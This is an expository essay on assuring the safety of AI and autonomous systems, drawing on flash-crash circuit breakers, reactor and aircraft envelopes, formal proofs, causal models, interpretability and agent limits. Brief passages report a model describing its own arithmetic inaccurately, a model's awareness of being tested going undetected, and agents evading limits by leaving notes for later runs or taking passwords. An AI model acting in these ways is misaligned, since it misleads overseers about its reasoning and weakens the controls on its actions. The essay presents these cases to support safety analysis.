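Other swarm research in 2026 has moved towards checks during operation. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports that only 8% of 330 papers on swarms included any outdoor experiments, and adds 140 outdoor drone flights across six deployments. The drones check for possible collisions using reachability analysis, which works out everywhere a drone could get to in the next few moments. Unlike a traffic jam, a collision can be defined simply in terms of pairs of drones. If no two drones collide, the swarm has no collisions between drones, so the check works without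 a prediction of the swarm's overall behaviour.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), is by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the two federal agencies that regulate futures and securities. It starts with a fund manager who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. At 2:32 p.m. the manager started a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

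This rule might have been sensible on a quiet day, but traders were already nervous about Greek debt and buyers were scarce. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, started selling the contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Long-term sellers as a group had sold a net 80,000, while long-term buyers had bought only about 50,000.

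At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, prices steadied and the contract began to recover, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. Because the original seller had not stopped, it is more likely that the pause helped. But this was a single event, and it can't be rerun without the pause to check.

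The pause also protected only one market. Many firms had switched off their own trading programs when prices moved strangely. Individual shares then ran out of buyers, and some sold for a penny. The circuit breakers for the whole stock market did not trigger, because at that time of day they required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index, which had fallen about 9%.

The cause of the 2010 flash crash remains in dispute. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing deceptive orders that they said had contributed to the crash.

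Regulators acted before the flash crash had been fully explained. In June 2010 they approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. From 2013 this rule was replaced by price bands, which block trades too far above or below a share's recent average price. The limit is typically 5% for large companies, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Under revised rules for the whole market, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day.

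### How a reactor's protection differs

Bloomfield and Wetherilt (2012), in *Computer trading and systemic risk*, compared these controls with the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. Both stop an operation when a measurement crosses a threshold, but nuclear engineers have far more reason to trust the threshold:

| | Reactor protection | Market controls in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Typically 20 to 30 physical quantities, used to infer the state of the plant | A few quantities, such as prices and message volumes |
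| Events it must handle | A schedule of faults, with protection for each | No agreed list |
| Chance of failing when needed | Target of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 for British primary systems | No stated target |
| Unnecessary shutdowns | A stated limit, such as one in ten years | No stated limit |
| Pace of change | Years for equipment, decades for plant design | Much faster, especially for trading programs |

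A reactor's fault schedule might include a partial loss of coolant flow. When the flow falls too low, the primary system drops control rods into the core. If that system fails, a second system of a different design injects boron, which also stops the reaction. Engineers can work this out in advance because they understand the physics and can infer the reactor's condition from outside. According to Bloomfield and Wetherilt, this is only partly true of a market, where experts disagree about whether a crash has warning signs.

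Traders also respond to the controls, unlike the pressure in a reactor, which does not rise because a relief valve is about to open. If traders expect a halt, they may rush to sell before it comes, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Critics call this the "magnet" effect. Bloomfield and Wetherilt found the evidence on whether halts and limits reduce volatility largely inconclusive.

False alarms have also been a problem. On 24 August 2015, the new price bands paused trading nearly 1,300 times in about 470 shares and funds. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds. Their prices depend on the shares they hold, so pauses in some of those shares made the funds harder to value.

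### Which method needs simple parts?

Models that link local rules to collective behaviour need simple, known parts. Dixon and colleagues could check the alpha algorithm because it was written down and fitted into a few modes. Bjerknes and Winfield's reliability model needs less detail, but it assumes that the robots are alike and fail in a few understood ways. If each robot ran a large neural network, an engineer would have no short rule to give the checker and no good reason to expect that trials with ten robots covered the important failures. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) relies on run-time checks for surveillance swarms that use language models.

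A crude limit can work even when a system's parts are complex. The exchange's safeguard worked without any information about who was selling or why. It needed a quantity it could measure instantly, the power to stop every trader in that market, and a stop that did little harm. A market can go five seconds without trades, but a swarm of drones would fall if its motors lost power for that long.

The drones' collision checks require an engineer to know how far each drone can travel in a given time, but not why it chose its route. The checks must still be trustworthy, and *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) argues that a software guard is open to the same attackers as the system it protects. The paper therefore puts the last line of defence outside the digital system.

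For groups of AI agents, this suggests that crude limits are more promising than predictive models, at least for now. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. An exchange can monitor the price, which is closely tied to the harm it wants to prevent, but an operator can't tell from any single number that a thousand agents are about to do damage.

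## What could replace the missing specification and failure data?

Developers of trained systems can measure many things, such as test scores, error rates and internal signals, but they usually lack a good reason to infer safety from those measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby want theories that lead "from something measured to something useful". Such an assurance theory explains why one kind of evidence supports a particular kind of claim, in general terms that engineers can check and reuse. It supplies what Toulmin called the warrant.

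### From test coverage to a useful claim

Bloomfield and Rushby take their example from avionics. Developers of the most critical flight software must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an aircraft's spoilers deploy if the pilot has armed them and either there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

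| Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in whether the spoilers are armed, and the outcome changes, so that condition matters. Other pairs of rows show the same for weight and wheel speed. For a decision with ten conditions, 11 tests can be enough, instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination.

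The measured claim, that the tests had this coverage and found no errors, supports the useful claim that the program has no unreachable code. The theory is that developers write the tests from the requirements, so code that implements no requirement, or that can never run, shows up as a gap in the coverage.

This theory does not carry over to neural networks. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a single image can exercise nearly every line of it. In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed instead counting how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate. But Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that test sets with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects.

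A mechanic's knowledge of how tyres wear suggests four tests for a replacement theory:

- **It states its conditions.** The mechanic's estimate holds for ordinary roads and not for a racetrack.
- **It predicts before anyone measures.** The mechanic can estimate next year's tread depth today.
- **Its error is known.** The estimate might be good to within a millimetre.
- **It survives an update of the system.** New tyres of the same type wear in much the same way, so the old records stay useful.

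These tests are demanding, and MC/DC would fail some of them, because nobody knows how many faults remain in a program with full coverage. Aviation makes up for this with long experience. A theory that fails some of the tests can still support a safety case, but the engineer needs something else to compensate.

### Proofs about a model of the world

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the most ambitious candidate, "guaranteed safe AI", in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. A world model describes the AI system's environment and predicts the effects of the system's outputs. A safety specification defines what counts as safe in terms of that world model. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee of how far the system meets the specification.

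A drone that holds its position in wind makes a simple example. Suppose that each second the controller removes 20% of the drone's distance from its target, and a gust adds at most 0.3 metres. This is the world model. The specification is that the drone must never be more than 2 metres from the target. From the edge of the permitted area, the worst possible distance one second later is

0.8 × 2 + 0.3 = 1.9 metres.

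A drone that starts within 2 metres therefore stays within 2 metres, however long it flies and whatever order the gusts come in, which no flight test could establish. But if a gust can add 0.5 metres, the drone could reach 2.1 metres and the proof fails.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, treat a car's automatic emergency brakes the same way. If *S* is the set of known safe states, the engineer has to show that braking from any state in *S* leaves the car in *S*. They stress that the engineer must first identify *S*, which is hard on an open road, where sensors are imperfect and new situations keep appearing.

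For realistic systems, finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Researchers therefore look for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies the property they want. In the drone example, the certificate is the 2-metre boundary, and checking it took one line of arithmetic. A direct proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable may be too hard to find, but researchers can train a second network to act as the certificate and check it with a small, trusted program.

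This approach states its conditions very well, but its weakness is that the world model may be wrong. If the verifier proves that the probability of harm is below 1 in a billion, but the engineers are only 99% confident in the world model, they can guarantee only that the probability is below about 1 in 100. The same arithmetic applied to the assessor whose 5% doubt far outweighed a claim of 1 in 1,000.

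Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model's assumptions may hold only part of the time, and want developers to represent the uncertainty in each part of the model. They also grade world models by level. Level 0 means there is no world model. At level 2, machine learning generates causal models, and developers check that it assigns enough probability to models that scientists have proposed. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. An audit could reduce the 1% doubt. Better statistics about the quantities already in the model may not. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model leaves out. If the drone's world model includes wind but no power lines, better wind data will not reveal the risk of hitting one.

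Power lines belong in the hazard analysis, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the proposal falls short there. They find that it covers only three of their eight engineering steps: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the product. They accept that the others may be implicit, but want explicit attention to hazard analysis, validation of the requirements and the overall assurance case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone steps.

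### What cheap proofs would change

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, has been testing a version of this idea since mid-2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that frontier models could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should only be deployed behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

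Both parts of the plan have changed. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for modelling and proof because general-purpose models were improving faster than it had expected. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said the leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

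A verified firewall would be valuable, but it is a much easier target than a general-purpose model because engineers can write down which messages it must block. It would show that AI can help to assure conventional software, but not that anyone can assure the AI.

Proof used to take a huge amount of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had spent about 20 person-years, including tool development, verifying seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI models can now write machine-checked proofs, and nobody has to trust the model, because a small program called a kernel checks every step. Dalrymple adds that a kernel is harder to game than a set of tests, since the proof has to cover all cases.

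Proofs that take little work to produce also help with updates. Developers can have an AI write a new proof for each new version, whereas an operating record would have to start again. This only works for properties that somebody can state and prove, so it helps more with a flight controller than with a chatbot.

As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must understand and audit. A model asked for a drone that provably never hits anyone could design one that never takes off. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions. A regulator also needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the version of the system in service.

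In aviation, making proofs easier to produce would mostly strengthen verification, and failures in verification have not caused modern accidents. AI developers have more to gain because verification is one of their weak points. But they would still have to do the hazard analysis, even if proofs took no effort.

### Causal models of the environment

Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, at the University of York, propose an approach that starts with hazards. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (2026) describes models of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The models cover the environment, the context and the system's internal state, and combine causal links with fixed constraints and probabilities.

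A structural causal model is a set of equations, each of which calculates one variable from its direct causes, usually with some element of chance. Unlike a purely statistical model, it lets engineers work out what would happen if they changed something. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of visibility. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how safety changes when visibility or a sensor gets worse.

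Speed in the rain shows why the difference matters. Suppose an automated car reacts in half a second and then brakes as hard as the road's grip allows. At *v* metres per second, with a friction coefficient *μ*, its stopping distance in metres is

0.5*v* + *v*² ÷ (2 × 9.81 × *μ*).

Suppose too that the car always slows down in the rain. Its operating record would include the first two rows of this table, but not the third:

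| Situation | Speed | Friction | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 20 m/s | 0.7 | 39 m |
| Wet road, car slows down | 14 m/s | 0.4 | 32 m |
| Wet road, speed held at 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 0.4 | 61 m |

A statistical model trained on the record would associate rain with shorter stopping distances. An engineer who used it to decide whether the car still needed to slow down could get a dangerously wrong answer. In the causal model, the engineer fixes the speed at 20 m/s, which removes the link from rain to speed but keeps the one from rain to friction. The resulting stopping distance is 61 metres.

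The engineer can turn this answer into a requirement that the camera detect obstacles at least 61 metres away if the car is to drive at 20 m/s in the wet. This partly closes the semantic gap, because the network now has a requirement that follows from a hazard, even though nobody has defined a pedestrian in pixels. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) develops a more detailed causal model of reduced friction and discusses how such models can guide data collection on real roads and in simulation.

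Causal models meet most of the four tests when they rest on physics. Their conditions are explicit, and engineers can use the models to predict results for combinations that nobody has tried. Much of a model also stays valid after an update. Retraining the car's network does not change how tyres grip a wet road, so engineers can keep the equation for grip and remeasure only the camera's detection range.

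The error is harder to know, because the modeller may have missed a cause or drawn a link the wrong way. High predictive accuracy would not rule out either fault. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that accuracy alone does not establish safety, because mistakes in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions.

Zou and colleagues present their method as suitable for any domain, but they illustrate it with automated driving. It is much harder to see what the equations would be for a general-purpose model, because users can ask it for anything and no physical constant, such as a friction coefficient, describes how people respond to bad advice.

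### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

Some regularities of training are precise enough to look like engineering laws. Scaling laws relate a model's size and the amount of training data to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of pieces of text in the training data. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes roughly a hundred times as much computing power and reduces the loss to 1.81. In other words, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next piece of text rises from about 14% to 16%.

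Such forecasts can be accurate before training finishes. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had also predicted fairly well how often GPT-4 would solve each of a set of coding problems, for most of the set.

The published error can also be wrong. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-examined the DeepMind formula in 2024 and got noticeably different constants. They also calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500.

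A safety case needs forecasts of particular abilities, and a loss of 1.81 does not tell anyone whether a model can break into a network. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities are absent in small models and appear in larger ones in a way that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the sudden jump often comes from the way researchers score the test. Suppose a task has ten steps, the steps succeed independently, and the model gets credit only if all ten are right:

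| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady progress on single steps looks like a sudden leap on a task that needs every step to succeed. Forecasters can follow the smoother per-step measure, but the leap is not harmless, because an attack that needs ten steps also fails if only nine succeed. Small errors in the per-step forecast also grow over the whole task. If the forecast success rate for each of ten steps is 90%, give or take 3 percentage points, the forecast for the whole task runs from 25% to 48%.

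Forecasts about longer tasks have had larger errors. In March 2025, METR estimated that the length of software tasks the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It measured length by how long a skilled person would need. It also noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Over 20 months, task length would grow about 7-fold if it doubled every seven months, and 32-fold if it doubled every four.

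ARIA's experience shows the practical effect such an error can have. The programme had set aside £18 million partly because it expected its work to need specially trained models. By November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. Ammann later cited an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. The estimate of how long this would have taken a human engineer ran from 2 to 17 weeks, so the human baseline was itself uncertain by a factor of more than eight.

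This is one programme's experience, not a systematic review of forecasts. But the people involved knew the field well and still underestimated progress, which is a more dangerous error than overestimating it when a safety case relies on a model being unable to do something.

Capability trends are less likely than most evidence to become outdated when a model is updated, because they describe a series of models instead of a single one. But they describe what models can do, and a safety case also needs evidence of what they will do. The 2026 experiments on fine-tuned models found no clear relationship between a model's size and its misbehaviour. For now, these trends are most useful for deciding when to repeat a hazard analysis. An engineer who relies on a model's inability to do something should assume that the ability may appear well before the date in the central forecast.

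### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. If they succeeded completely, engineers would regain something close to design knowledge. They could compare the network's mechanism with a requirement, much as they now compare code with a specification.

Researchers have come close to this for very small networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means starting again from zero after 112, like the hours on a clock. The network represented each number as angles on circles and used trigonometry to add the angles. They could test this explanation by removing the parts of the calculation that should be essential if it was correct.

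Jason Gross and colleagues went further in 2024 and used explanations of this kind to prove minimum levels of accuracy for small networks trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Running a network on every possible input can also prove such a bound, but this soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Understanding the mechanism allowed shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds.

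The same work shows why this is hard to scale up. No explanation captures everything a network does, and a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever is left unexplained. Suppose the unexplained part of each of 100 steps can shift the result by up to 1%. Random errors would mostly cancel and typically add up to about 10%, but in the worst case they add up to 100%, which makes the proof useless.

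Explanations of large models are much less complete. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the calculations behind individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one case, they found that the model added two numbers along parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead gave the school method of carrying the one, so an engineer can't get a model's specification simply by asking for it.

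The interpretability results of 2026 have been useful but hard to rely on. Blocking the "persona" signals during training stopped emergent misalignment, but researchers still dispute the explanation. For Claude Mythos Preview, the internal measure of test awareness missed about 73% of the turns in which the model mentioned a test, and nobody can calculate how many it missed in which the model was aware of a test but didn't mention it.

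Interpretability can meet the prediction test in particular experiments, but its error is either large or unknown. It also handles updates poorly, because retraining can change the mechanism, and researchers then have to check whether the old explanation still holds.

Interpretability is currently more useful for challenging a safety case than for supporting one, because finding a dangerous mechanism is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. If researchers identify a signal that makes a model behave better in tests, and suppressing it changes the model's behaviour, the developer has good reason to stop and investigate. If they find no such signal, the model may not have one, or their tools may have missed it.

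### Can architecture and experience do the job instead?

Engineers have often managed without a detailed theory of a component. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a person can monitor an animal's health through its temperature, breathing and heart rate without modelling its organs in detail. Engineers can similarly define a region in which a system is safe and use a guard to keep it there. They can also change the system's environment to fit their model. For example, a warehouse operator can put a fence round the robots instead of trying to predict how visitors will walk among them.

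Experience can also replace theory. Nobody has a theory that turns DO-178C's software levels into failure rates, yet certified flight software has an excellent record. Waymo's crash data support a strong safety claim about its cars without explaining how their networks work. On this view, developers should surround a model with guards, release it gradually and learn from the results, instead of waiting for a science of neural networks that may never be developed.

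This is a good argument against demanding a complete theory of the network, but relying on architecture still requires some theory. A thermometer is useful to a vet because physiology explains what a high temperature means. The designers of a guard need a similar reason to think that whatever it measures is a reliable sign of danger. Physics provides that reason for the fenced robots, whose top speed and stopping distance determine how far away the fence must be. For an AI agent with access to a company's computers, nobody has a short list of measurements that would show the company is safe.

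Adding a second, independently developed system does not avoid the problem, because the two may share causes of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that such diversity probably increases safety significantly but increases justifiable confidence much less.

Operating experience is most useful when designs change slowly and early failures are survivable. Aviation built its record over decades of cautious changes. Waymo could begin with a human at the wheel, and a crash in one city did not endanger people in the others. Developers who replace a general-purpose model every few months have much less time to learn from each version, and they cannot wait for an operating record to reveal a hazard that could be catastrophic the first time it occurs.

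So the need for a theory depends on where the system will work. The operator of the fenced warehouse can largely ignore what happens inside the robots' networks, as long as the robots cannot get through the fence and something stops them when a person opens the gate. If the operator removes the fence so that robots and staff can share the floor, the safety case must also give a reason to believe that the robots will notice people, including someone carrying a mattress.

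## How is a safe operating envelope set and defended?

The fence around the warehouse robots marks one of the simplest operating envelopes, because its boundary is visible. Most envelopes have invisible boundaries, such as a temperature limit or a combination of speed and load. Engineers have to choose those boundaries, show that the system is safe everywhere inside them, and make sure that something reacts before the system crosses one.

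### Reactors, aircraft and cars

Reactor operators work with several limits, one inside another. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, explains them in its guide *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*, using the temperature of the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Operators monitor the coolant instead, and rely on an analysis that relates its temperature to that of the tubes. As the coolant gets hotter, it passes:

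- the range for steady operation
- an alarm setting, at which staff start to correct the problem
- the limit for normal operation
- the safety system setting, at which automatic protection starts
- the safety limit, beyond which the fuel may release significant amounts of radioactive material.

The gaps between these levels allow for delay and measurement error. Suppose that the worst credible fault heats the coolant by 2°C a second, the protection takes 3 seconds to take effect, and the thermometer may be wrong by 1°C. The protection must then start at least 7°C below the safety limit. If the protection took 6 seconds, the gap would have to be 13°C. The *Technical specifications* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations likewise requires the automatic protection to correct the problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. If the reactor exceeds one anyway, the operator must shut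 it down and may not restart it without the regulator's permission.

An aircraft's flight envelope is a region on a graph of airspeed against load factor, which is lift divided by weight. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope* section requires the structure to be strong enough at every combination of airspeed and load factor on and within the boundary. Other envelopes describe where a pilot or autopilot can keep control, and these depend on more than the airframe. *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Overactuated Aircraft* (2020) used 10,000 simulations to estimate one such envelope. The time allowed for recovery had the largest effect on its size, and a lighter aircraft had a larger envelope.

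ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out how to describe an automated vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to drive safely. The description covers the roads, the surroundings (such as weather, light and radio coverage) and moving objects such as other traffic. The standard distinguishes this domain from the target operational domain (the real conditions in which somebody plans to use the vehicle) and the current operational domain (the conditions around it right now). For example, a taxi designed for dry roads might have a target domain that includes a city's winters.

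ISO accepts that no practical description will cover everything in the target domain. It therefore calls for an objectively defined boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it. But its standard does not set requirements for monitoring the conditions, so a developer who writes "light rain only" still has to show that the car can detect how hard it is raining. The IAEA is stricter about reactors. It calls for each limit to be stated in quantities that staff can measure directly or relate to something measurable, so they can tell whether the plant has breached it.

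The design basis describes the events that may happen to a system while it is within its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it is allowed to run. The analysis of those events helps set the envelope's limits. For example, if an accident analysis assumes that the coolant starts below a certain temperature, American rules require an operating limit that keeps it below that temperature.

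The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary defines beyond design-basis accidents as accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. That judgement can be wrong. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan withstood an earthquake in 2011, but keeping every temperature within its limits beforehand could not have protected it from the tsunami that followed, which was about 14 metres high when the operator's assessments had assumed about 6.

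### States that are already lost

An envelope that excludes only accidents is too large. A car travelling at 92 km/h on an icy road, 100 metres from a stopped lorry, has not yet hit anything. But it needs about 123 metres to stop, so braking can no longer prevent the crash. Actions that seem to break no constraint can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

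The viability kernel leaves out these lost states. Let *L* be the set of states that break no constraint. As *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) defines it, the kernel over unlimited time is

viability kernel = all states *x* in *L* from which at least one choice of control keeps the system in *L* for ever.

A safe envelope has to lie inside the kernel, and the system has to use a control that keeps it there. A car that is able to stop in time can still crash if its software doesn't brake.

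*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes a way to compute the kernel by trimming. Engineers start with all the states from which some action avoids immediate failure. They delete every state from which all actions lead out of the set. Those deletions may leave other states with no action that stays in the set, so they repeat the check until a pass deletes nothing. The remaining states are the kernel of the simplified model.

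The method usually needs a grid, which has a trillion cells if each of six variables takes 100 values. A coarse grid can also produce a computed safe region that includes unsafe states, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), which proposes a method whose errors always make the safe region too small.

Often engineers don't need the whole kernel. They can choose a smaller region and show that the system never has to leave it, as the drone's 2-metre boundary did. A barrier function *h* is positive inside such a region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The barrier condition, which *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) treats in detail, is that in every state of the region some available control achieves

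rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*,

where *α* is a positive constant. In words, the safety margin may shrink, but never faster than in proportion to what is left of it. At the edge, where *h* is zero, it may not shrink at all.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, *h* can be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. On a dry road at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the stopping distance is 39 metres. If the obstacle is 100 metres away, *h* is 61 metres and shrinks by 20 metres per second at constant speed. With *α* at 0.5 per second, *h* may shrink by up to 30.5 metres per second, so the car need not brake yet. When the obstacle is 79 metres away, *h* is 40 metres and the limit is 20 metres per second, so the car has to start slowing. Full braking always satisfies the condition, as long as the tyres have at least the grip used in the stopping-distance formula.

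A guard can apply this rule to a neural network's output even if nobody understands how the network works. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a research jet for testing new control software. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) explains that the jet restricts experimental software to a smaller envelope than its own and gives control to a safety pilot if the software breaks any of a list of limits. The smaller envelope leaves the pilot some room to recover.

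### How fast may the car drive?

Engineers can also use the stopping-distance formula from the rain example in reverse, to find a safe speed. Suppose a car can detect an obstacle 60 metres ahead and reacts in 0.5 seconds. Its top safe speed *v*, in metres per second, is the solution of

0.5*v* + *v*² ÷ (2 × 9.81 × *μ*) = 60,

where *μ* is the friction between tyres and road. With a friction of 0.7, on a dry road, the answer is about 92 km/h. With 0.3, on an icy one, it is about 63 km/h.

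The arithmetic is exact, but only some of the inputs are facts:

| Input | Status |
|---|---|
| The braking formula and the strength of gravity | Facts |
| Reaction time of 0.5 seconds | Measured on the car |
| Detection distance of 60 metres | Measured in tests, and assumed for obstacles unlike those in the tests |
| Friction of 0.7 on dry roads | Measured on some roads, and assumed for the rest |
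| Friction of 0.3 on icy roads | Assumed as a worst case |
| The obstacle stands still, the road is level and the brakes use all the available grip | Assumed |

The worst-case friction is the most doubtful assumption. A value of 0.3 is typical of packed snow or rough ice, but smooth ice can be closer to 0.1, which would reduce the safe speed to about 37 km/h. The detection distance may also depend on the neural network. If the network detects a person carrying a mattress only at 50 metres, the safe speed on a dry road is 83 km/h instead of 92. Some events are outside this car's design basis. For example, if a child steps out 5 metres ahead, the car could not stop in time at any speed in the table below.

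The car also has to detect that the road is icy. Suppose a patch of ice comes into view 60 metres ahead, and the car starts to slow only after a delay. An obstacle on the ice may come into view at any moment, also 60 metres away, so the car must always be able to stop within 60 metres on a road that is partly dry and partly icy.

| Delay before the car starts to slow | Top safe speed on the dry road |
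|---|---|
| None | 92 km/h |
| 1 second | 80 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 70 km/h |
| 3 seconds or more | 63 km/h |

For example, with a one-second delay at 80 km/h, the car is 38 metres from the ice when it starts to slow. If an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead at that moment, the car travels 11 metres before it brakes, then 27 metres braking on dry road and 22 metres braking on ice, and stops just in time.

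With a three-second delay in detecting ice, the car has to drive as slowly on dry roads as on icy ones wherever there might be ice. The delay shrinks the operating envelope, even with the same tyres and brakes, because the car can't determine in time which part of the envelope applies.

### What a defence has to show

The defence of an envelope has three parts, and evidence for one of them is no substitute for the others.

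Engineers can rarely test every point in the operating envelope, so to claim that the system is safe throughout, they need a reason to believe that the points between the tests are no worse. The braking formula provides one, because a lower speed or better grip never makes the stopping distance longer. If the car is safe at the highest speed and lowest friction in its envelope, it is safe at every other combination. Nobody has a similar rule for the network that detects pedestrians. It may work at noon and at midnight but fail at dusk, so testing only the extremes doesn't show that it is safe in between.

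**The system can detect when it is leaving the envelope.** If the car recognises 99% of icy patches in time and meets 200 of them in a winter, it will drive onto about two of them too fast. A warning system also has to deal with conditions that nobody listed. The IAEA's rule is that staff should bring a plant to a safe state without delay if they do not understand its state or it behaves in an unpredicted way. This rule treats the plant as outside the envelope whenever staff do not know whether it is inside. A car could apply the same rule to camera images unlike any in its training data, although such images are hard to detect.

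**Enough margin remains to respond.** The margin must cover the fastest rate of approach to the boundary multiplied by the total delay, plus the measurement error. A larger margin leaves less room for normal operation. The IAEA also wants enough room between normal operation and the safety settings to keep the protection from acting too often. If the delay requires a wide margin and normal operation fluctuates a lot, very little usable envelope may remain.

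The second part is probably the weakest for most trained systems. Engineers can often establish how quickly a machine stops, and they can restrict it to conditions they have tested. But if they use another neural network to recognise the boundary, they need evidence about that network too.

### What are the variables for an AI agent?

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "viability domain" for a safe region that a guard can monitor from outside, which is an attractive idea for AI agents. But Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, points out that current safety practice is restricted to deterministic systems in well-defined surroundings. A general-purpose agent is neither deterministic nor confined to such surroundings, and nobody has an agreed list of variables for it. There are some candidates:

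| Variable | Example of a limit | What it restricts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Handle billing questions only | The hazards that engineers must analyse | A harmful request looks like a billing question |
| Tools | A search engine, but no command line | The kinds of action available | Harmless tools are dangerous in combination |
| Permissions | Read customer records but not change them | The damage from one action | The agent obtains another user's password |
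| Running time | Stop after 30 minutes | Long plans and errors that build up | The agent leaves notes for a later run |
| Copies | At most 20 at once | Total damage | Another system can start more copies |

Limits on several variables have to work together. Suppose a customer service agent may refund up to £50 at a time. If 200 copies of the agent can each make 30 refunds an hour for eight hours, they can give away £2.4 million in a day. A shared budget of £20,000 a day would cap the daily loss at that amount, whatever the copies did and why.

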